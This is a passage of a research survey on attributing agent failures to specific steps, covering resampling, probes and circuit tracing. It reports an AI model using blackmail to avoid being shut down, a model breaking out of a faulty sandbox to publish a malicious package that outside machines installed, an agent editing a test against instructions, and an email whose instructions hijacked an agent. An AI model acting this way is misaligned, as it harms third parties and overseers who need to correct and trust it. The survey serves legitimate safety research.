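In one of the study's eight runs, a financial adviser built on Llama 3.1 70B was told to favour extreme frugality but recommended a $1,000 chair. The method gave its highest score to an earlier message in which the user said that an expensive laptop, bought against the agent's advice, had helped to earn $800. In another run, it gave the highest score to an email containing instructions that hijacked the agent. Five people had separately marked the sentences they thought responsible, and across all cases, 94% of the method's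 first choices were among the sentences they agreed on. This shows that the method picks sentences people find plausible, but not that those sentences influenced the model.

The scores also depend on order. If a later summary repeats the note, the note gets the credit and the summary gets very little, even if either alone would have been enough. More seriously, the method can score only what is in the context. If the coding agent edited the test because a summary had left out the programmer's prohibition, the method has no component to attribute the edit to.

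Other researchers use activations to predict whether a whole run will fail. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports probes that did this after one round of a text-based crafting game, with an AUROC of 86% for one small model and 81% for another. In a simulated shop, the AUROC for one model rose from 59% after the first round to 90% after the third. Predicting failure this early doesn't by itself show that something inside the agent has already gone wrong.

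*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) finds that failure predictors for coding agents mostly pick up how hard the problem is and how able the model is, and very little about the particular run. The cause matters because only a bad run is worth retrying, while a hard problem may need a person and a weak model needs replacing. Many predictors learn from public records that contain one attempt per model and problem, which makes the three causes impossible to separate. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) sets up a fairer test, with probes after the first, third, fifth and tenth turns, comparisons between runs of the same task, and a baseline that uses only the length of the run so far. The web agent's probe should pass a test like this before anyone takes its 80% as a sign of commitment.

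### A laboratory's analysis of its own agent

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left the models connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside machines installed it. Throughout the run of 1,881 actions, the model's reasoning described the internet it had reached as a simulation.

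Anthropic's first report, in July, took those statements more or less at face value and treated the incidents as closer to operational failures. The later assessment withdrew that judgment after investigators had examined the model's activations and rerun parts of the transcript. They wanted to know whether the model really took the internet to be simulated, which no single output could show.

The model explicitly described the environment as simulated in its reasoning at 234 actions. At 44 of these (19%), a natural-language autoencoder's descriptions of the activations suggested that the environment was real. Another tool, which measured how closely activations resembled those that usually precede a given word, found signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences about the simulation, against 8.2% in comparable text. Anthropic calls these results inconclusive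 on their own and only weakly suggestive of hidden doubts. The autoencoder's descriptions are sometimes fabricated, and its description of an answer as "building a justification for continuing" may have been a paraphrase of text that did so openly. The investigators had more confidence in reading the model's reasoning and asking it questions, methods whose weaknesses they know better.

The experiments on the text were more revealing. Investigators showed each tool result from the run to a fresh copy of Mythos 5, without the rest of the context, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real. During the run, the original model had clearly called about 1% of them real and had called 72% part of the simulation. The comparison isn't quite even, because the copies were asked directly while the original had to raise the matter itself,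 but the original still took a position on most of the results. The tool results were the same in both cases, so the accumulated context must have made much of the difference.

In another experiment, investigators made it more obvious that the internet was real, just before the model committed to the upload. The share of continuations in which the model said that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but its actions hardly changed, and it went outside its permitted environment in about 45% of continuations either way. A complete circuit explanation of why the model wrote "simulated" could therefore have left its actions unexplained, so it matters which token a researcher chooses to trace. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the live internet stopped the original plan completely, and even then some runs looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

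The answers also changed abruptly when the harness replaced the conversation with a summary. Investigators stopped the transcript at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. The share of answers that acknowledged this possibility peaked at about 88% soon after the model chose its plan, fell to nearly zero after the first summary, and jumped to about 40% after the second. The weights stayed the same, so a chain of explanations for this run would have to cover the passes that wrote the two summaries, even though writing them was not an action against anyone.

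Investigators also tested how long an instruction keeps its effect by inserting a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of continuations when the reminder was the last thing in the context, 55% when one turn of the model's own activity followed it, 45% after two turns and 40% after three. Without a reminder it never stopped. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw it in the two other incidents it studied closely. It hasn't traced the mechanism, but the effect would make a good target for circuit tracing because the reminder and the decision are the same each time and most of the change happens within a single turn.

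## Which steps matter: evidence from resampling the rest of the run

Anthropic's investigators measured the effect of the reminder about scope by letting the model continue many times from the same point and counting how often it stopped. Researchers who study written reasoning apply this method, called resampling, to every sentence of a chain of thought to find which ones determined the answer. If a few steps determine the outcome of most runs, someone chaining explanations could trace circuits for only those steps.

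### Replacing one sentence

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan and colleagues cut a chain of thought just before the sentence they want to test. The model then writes on from the cut to a final answer, 100 times, so each continuation begins with a replacement for the original sentence. The researchers discard continuations whose replacement means much the same as the original, judging by a small model that turns sentences into vectors. They compare the remaining answers with those the model gives when it continues with the original sentence in place:

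$$\text{importance}(S) = \sum_a p'(a)\,\ln\frac{p'(a)}{p(a)}.$$

Here $p(a)$ is the share of continuations that reach answer $a$ when sentence $S$ is kept, and $p'(a)$ is the share when a different sentence replaces it. The sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

In an invented example, the coding agent notes at step 21 that the expected value in the test looks wrong, and the outcome measured is whether it edits the test. With the note in place, 25 of 100 continuations end in an edit. When the run is resampled 100 times from just before the note, 40 of the replacements say much the same thing, and 10 of those lead to an edit. The other 60 say something else, such as that the agent should reread the function, and 3 of those lead to an edit. The filter keeps only these 60, so the edit rates compared are 5% and 25%, and the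 note's importance is 0.14. Without the filter, the rates would be 13% and 25%, and the importance only 0.04.

The filter matters most for sentences that are almost fully predictable from the context, such as the next line of a sum, because nearly every replacement repeats them. In those cases it also leaves few continuations to count, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates become unreliable with fewer than about ten.

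The main experiment used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It covered one correct and one incorrect solution to each of ten mathematics problems, with resampling at every sentence. Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt influenced the answer more than sentences that computed something or recalled a fact, although computation was the most common kind (33% of sentences, against 16% for planning). An 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave a similar ranking.

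One problem asked how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 needs. The model multiplied five digits by four and got 20, which is wrong because the leading zero doesn't count. As it wrote these sentences, its chance of ending with the right answer, 19, fell steadily. The chance rose sharply when it proposed converting the number to decimal. Of five published replacements for that sentence, two led to the right answer. The researchers would have missed this rise if they had made the model answer immediately after each sentence, as some earlier studies did, because the proposal helps only once the model has carried it out.

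### Stated reasons in the blackmail scenario

A single chain of thought shows that a sentence came before an answer, but not that the answer depended on it. *Thought Branches* (Macar et al.) gives an example from a model that screened job applicants. When the model wrote "Therefore, the answer is no", it rejected the candidate 99% of the time, but the sentence had almost no effect because the earlier text had already determined the decision.

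Macar and colleagues used resampling to study a scenario that Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic designed in 2025, in which some models resort to blackmail. An AI system that handles a company's email learns that an executive will wipe it at 5 pm and that he is having an affair. Macar and colleagues collected 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail from each of four open reasoning models, and resampled 100 times at every sentence. Self-preservation was the stated motive in some sentences, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations".

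Deleting a sentence once is a poor test of its importance, because the model may write the same thing again a few lines later. The researchers therefore measured each sentence's resilience. They resampled from the cut and looked for the new sentence closest in meaning to the deleted one. If it was close enough, they cut there and resampled again, counting the rounds until the idea stopped coming back. They also recalculated importance using only continuations in which the idea never returned. Suppose the coding agent's doubt came back later in 24 of the 60 continuations that began differently, including all 3 that ended in an edit. None of the other 36 ended in an edit, so the comparison becomes 0% against 25%, and the importance doubles to 0.29.

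Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after one to four rounds, sooner than any other kind, and their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003, equivalent to a shift of two to four percentage points in a yes-or-no outcome near 50%. Sentences that planned the blackmail came back more persistently, and their importance was higher once they stopped coming back. The simpler measure, which doesn't account for ideas that return, had rated all kinds of sentence about equally important.

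This is good evidence that the stated reason didn't drive the decision, but weaker evidence about the motive. The prompt includes information about the wipe and an instruction to consider what the model's situation means for its goals, and both stay in the context whatever the researchers delete. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and note that a black-box method could miss a motive that exists only in the activations. Testing the motive itself would require changing the prompt, for example so that the executive plans to wipe some other system.

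The result supports circuit researchers who warn that a goal can fit everything an agent did and still be the wrong explanation. But the resilience of the plans supports the view that agents need explanations above the circuit level. If the model reaches the same plan through many different sentences, the plan explains more than the particular forward passes that wrote it in one run.

The researchers also tried to deter the blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns. Handwritten sentences, and sentences taken from other chains of thought, changed the blackmail rate very little on average. When the researchers instead selected sentences with the same meaning from those the model had produced at that point, the effects were much larger, and sometimes eliminated blackmail. The model more often ignored text that didn't fit what it had been writing. Activation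 patching may have a similar weakness, since it inserts values from another input.

### Influence spread over many sentences

Another experiment in *Thought Branches* found no turning points. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a claim that a professor favoured answer B. They chose 40 questions where the hint worked, and for each a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then pasted the first part of that chain under the same question without the hint and sampled 100 answers.

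The model gave the hinted answer more often as more of the chain was pasted in. The increase was usually gradual, with no one sentence responsible for it. The hint seems to have biased many small choices, including whether to go back and check, since the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in hinted chains. A researcher who wanted to explain the answer with circuits would have no obvious sentence to start from.

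### Receiver heads and blocked attention

Bogdan and colleagues looked for signs of important sentences in the network's attention patterns. For each attention head, they averaged the attention from all later sentences to each earlier one, leaving out the four sentences immediately after it. Some heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrate their attention on a few sentences. Planning, doubting and checking sentences received the most attention from these heads.

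Switching off 512 receiver heads, out of the model's 1,920 heads, lowered accuracy on 32 problems from 64% to 28%. Switching off 512 other heads from the same layers lowered it to 37%. Switching off 128 heads of either kind made no clear difference. So receiver heads seem to matter somewhat more than others, but they are a large and partly redundant group, unlike the two heads that carry out induction in a small model.

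Attention was a poor substitute for resampling. Across the 20 solutions, the rank correlation between a sentence's receiver-head score and its influence on later sentences under resampling averaged 0.22. Sentences that checked earlier work received a lot of attention but had little influence on the answer. A sentence's position also affects its score, since a sentence late in the text shares attention with more earlier sentences.

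The researchers also blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured the effect on every later sentence. In the problem about binary digits, blocking the sentence that first questioned the 20-digit answer had a large effect on two later sentences, one stating the conflicting answer of 19 and one explaining the conflict. The researchers describe this pattern of proposal, conflict and resolution as a tentative circuit in the chain of thought. However, the parts of this circuit are sentences, and the links show only that later text drew on earlier text. Finding out what the attention heads carried between them would require tracing features at those positions. Blocking attention also puts the network in a state that never occurs in normal use.

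### Redrawing one step of an agent's run

Aghzal and colleagues argued that an agent's steps have no comparable baseline. Resampling provides one, because all the continuations it compares start from the same history. But it can mislead when applied to agents. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) resamples one action, lets the agent continue, and compares the result with the recorded outcome. All the later actions change too, so an early step that had no effect can look important.

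*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) proves this with an artificial run of four steps. Steps 1 and 3 have no effect. Step 2 retrieves one of two items at random, and step 4 acts on the retrieved item 90% of the time and otherwise does the opposite. Half of the final score depends on step 2 and half on step 4. In the recorded run, both steps went well and the score was 1.

| Step | What it does | Loss of score when the step is redrawn | Rise in expected score across the step |
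|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | Retrieves an item | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 3 | Nothing | 0.05 | 0 |
| 4 | Acts on the item | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Redrawing step 1 also redraws step 2, so both steps are assigned the same effect. The last column uses the same probabilities to compare the expected score just before and just after each step. In that column, the empty steps get zero. *Thought Anchors* makes this kind of comparison when it samples continuations with and without a sentence.

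Shah proposes choosing the latest step at which a redraw still changes the outcome. On Mahale's example that is always step 4, the last chance to rescue the run, although step 2 made most of the difference. Mahale prefers to keep the later random draws fixed. This gives steps 1 and 3 an effect of zero, but in about one run in ten it also gives step 2 zero. This happens when step 4 does the opposite of step 2, because the two halves of the score then add up to the same total whichever item the agent retrieved.

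### Coding agents restarted in the middle

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of whether few or many steps decide an agent's run, in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. They ran two open Qwen models on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from software projects, eight times per task. They then took failed runs, rebuilt the files as they were after various steps, and let the agent continue from each point 8 to 32 times. They used the share of continuations that fixed the bug to estimate the agent's chance of success from that point. On average, they needed 331 continuations per failed run.

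A failure counts as a cliff if one drop in the chance of success accounts for at least half of the total loss, and as erosion if none does. If the chance of success goes from 0.50 to 0.48, 0.10 and 0, the largest drop is 0.38, or 76% of the loss, so the failure is a cliff. If it goes from 0.50 to 0.38, 0.25, 0.12 and 0, the largest drop is 0.13, or 26% of the loss, so the failure is erosion.

| | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.5-9B |
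|---|---|---|
| Runs that fixed the bug | 68% | 34% |
| Failed runs studied | 47 | 60 |
| Cliffs | 17 | 20 |
| Erosion | 30 | 40 |
| Typical position of the largest drop | 28% of the way through | 27% of the way through |

About a third of the failed runs therefore had a single decisive step, while in the rest the chance of success fell over several steps. The sudden drops favour the case for chaining, because a few explained passes might account for most of the failure. The gradual declines favour at least the weak form of the view that long behaviour depends on feedback. For these runs, a researcher would have to explain many steps that each did little harm, and how each one changed the context for the next.

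In 35 of the 47 runs of the larger model, the largest drop in success rate came at or before the agent's first edit to the code. The agent was usually reading something at that step, which means little by itself because 75% of all steps were reads. But in the four runs that Shen and colleagues examined closely, the agent had usually just adopted a wrong diagnosis. In one, it ran a file search that led it to the wrong class, and the number of successful continuations fell from 9 of 32 to none. A programmer would probably want the short, belief-level explanation that the agent settled on the wrong class. A circuit explanation would address why the model chose that search.

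Other, weaker evidence also suggests that early steps matter. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compared successful and failed runs on the same tasks and found that how coding agents spend their opening steps strongly predicts success. *Divergent Paths* (2026) trained a representation of agents' histories in which successful and failed runs of the same task move apart as the runs get longer. Neither result shows which step caused the outcome.

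The cliff and erosion figures apply only to tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The researchers chose tasks that the agent had solved in two to six of its eight attempts, which left 21 of the 150 for the larger model. That model solved 77 tasks every time and 28 never. Step limits also affected the results, because 31% of the larger model's continuations ran out of steps. When the researchers gave ten runs their full allowance of steps again, eight kept their label of cliff or erosion, but the largest drop stayed within three steps of its old position in only six.

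### Choosing what to trace

To trace the coding agent selectively, a researcher would first restart the run from different steps to find the one at which the agent became likely to edit the test. The researcher would then resample sentences within that step and build attribution graphs for the few tokens where the continuations diverge. Ten graphs at two hours each would take 20 hours, while graphing all 6,000 passes would take about 12,000. An erosion failure with six important steps might need 60 graphs, or 120 hours, and the researcher would also have to explain how those steps affected one another.

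Finding the right step is difficult. When Shen and colleagues simulated their search on curves fitted to the real data, it identified the step with the largest drop only 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time. The point after which the run was almost certainly lost was easier to find, and typically came six steps after the largest drop. Circuit tracing needs an exact token, so a range of several steps still leaves more than a thousand passes to choose from.

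An agent's first mistake is an obvious step to examine, because mistakes cluster. According to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), the next step in software tasks was wrong 40.4% of the time after a wrong step, against 3.0% after a correct one. Other models don't seem able to find the first mistake reliably by reading the transcript, though this takes much less compute than restarting the agent. When Shen and colleagues gave four leading models that study's labelling instructions, only 7 of 162 labels marked the decisive step. Shen and colleagues also restarted the agent before and after 95 labelled steps, and at 64 of them its chance of success didn't fall at all. A human annotator did slightly better, with no fall at 5 of 10 steps.

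The judges tended to mark the edit where a wrong idea shows up in the code, rather than the step where the agent picked it up. The probes that Zheng and colleagues trained to find an agent's earliest mistake may have the same problem, since they also learned from labels. *ToolAnchor* (2026) may have it too, because it uses a teacher model to guess which rounds of a search agent's run were pivotal. The guesses are spread widely, with most in the first 10 to 20 rounds.

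Measured chances of success are more useful than a judge's labels for deciding when to restart a run. At the points where Shen and colleagues' data favoured starting again, 240 real restarts succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 26% for continuing. Restarting at the step a judge had labelled gave slightly worse results on average.

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, tested whether an agent's uncertainty could show which steps are most worth correcting. They took 1,864 runs by two agents on three benchmarks and tried four kinds of correction at every step except the last: a prompt to reflect on the goal, feedback from a critic, an action written by a stronger model, and advice based on past failures. This gave about 82,000 continuations. On failed runs in AppWorld, a set of simulated phone apps, the best of 14 uncertainty measures had a median rank correlation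 of only 0.15 with the benefit of correcting each step.

The best step at which to intervene also depended on the kind of correction. Within a run, the rankings of steps for different kinds of correction correlated at only 0.02 to 0.19, so the best step for a critic can be a poor one for advice. *CausalFlow* (2026) likewise looks for steps where a replacement turns failure into success, and the steps it finds must depend on which replacements it tries. Before choosing a step to trace, a researcher has to decide whether to look for where the agent lost its chance of success or where a correction could have restored it.

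Li and colleagues did get useful results by training a small predictor on all the uncertainty measures to predict the measured effects of corrections. It raised scores by an average of 7.8 points over leaving the agents alone. A similar predictor might narrow the search for steps to trace, once someone has generated the continuations needed to train it.

### What resampling can't reach

Generating those continuations takes a lot of compute. The chains of thought in *Thought Anchors* average about 144 sentences, so resampling a chain of that length 100 times from each sentence takes 14,400 continuations. If each is half as long as the original on average, the model writes some 30 million tokens to explain a chain of 4,208. An agent's continuation may also involve running tests or waiting for web pages. Macar and colleagues consider their method more suitable for studying runs afterwards than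 for monitoring them live.

The researcher must also be able to restore the environment. Shen and colleagues worked in isolated containers and checked every restored state against the original, but still had to abandon about a quarter of the runs because some commands printed different values each time. Shah tested only synthetic cases and did not cover real tools with side effects.

Resampling by sentence or step also assumes that these are the right units. A single word may determine the outcome, or an idea may develop over several sentences. *token level forking paths in reasoning traces some examples*, a post on the forum LessWrong, resamples at single tokens, the level at which circuit tracing also starts. It covers only a few examples, and its author claims no rigorous findings.

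Even a perfect measurement of influence doesn't reveal the mechanism, since two agents with the same influence measurements may have different circuits. Resampling also can't detect influence at a step where the model always does the same thing. In Mahale's example, if step 4 always acted on the retrieved item, resampling that step would show zero effect even though half the score depends on it.

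This matters most for consistent misbehaviour. If the coding agent edited the test in every continuation from every point, the curve would be flat and no step would stand out. Similarly, the larger Qwen model's 28 hopeless tasks had no step at which it lost its chance of success. The edit might still come from one identifiable circuit, for example one that gives the programmer's prohibition too little weight. To find it, the researcher would have to change something that resampling leaves fixed, such as the wording of the prohibition, and compare runs with and without the change.
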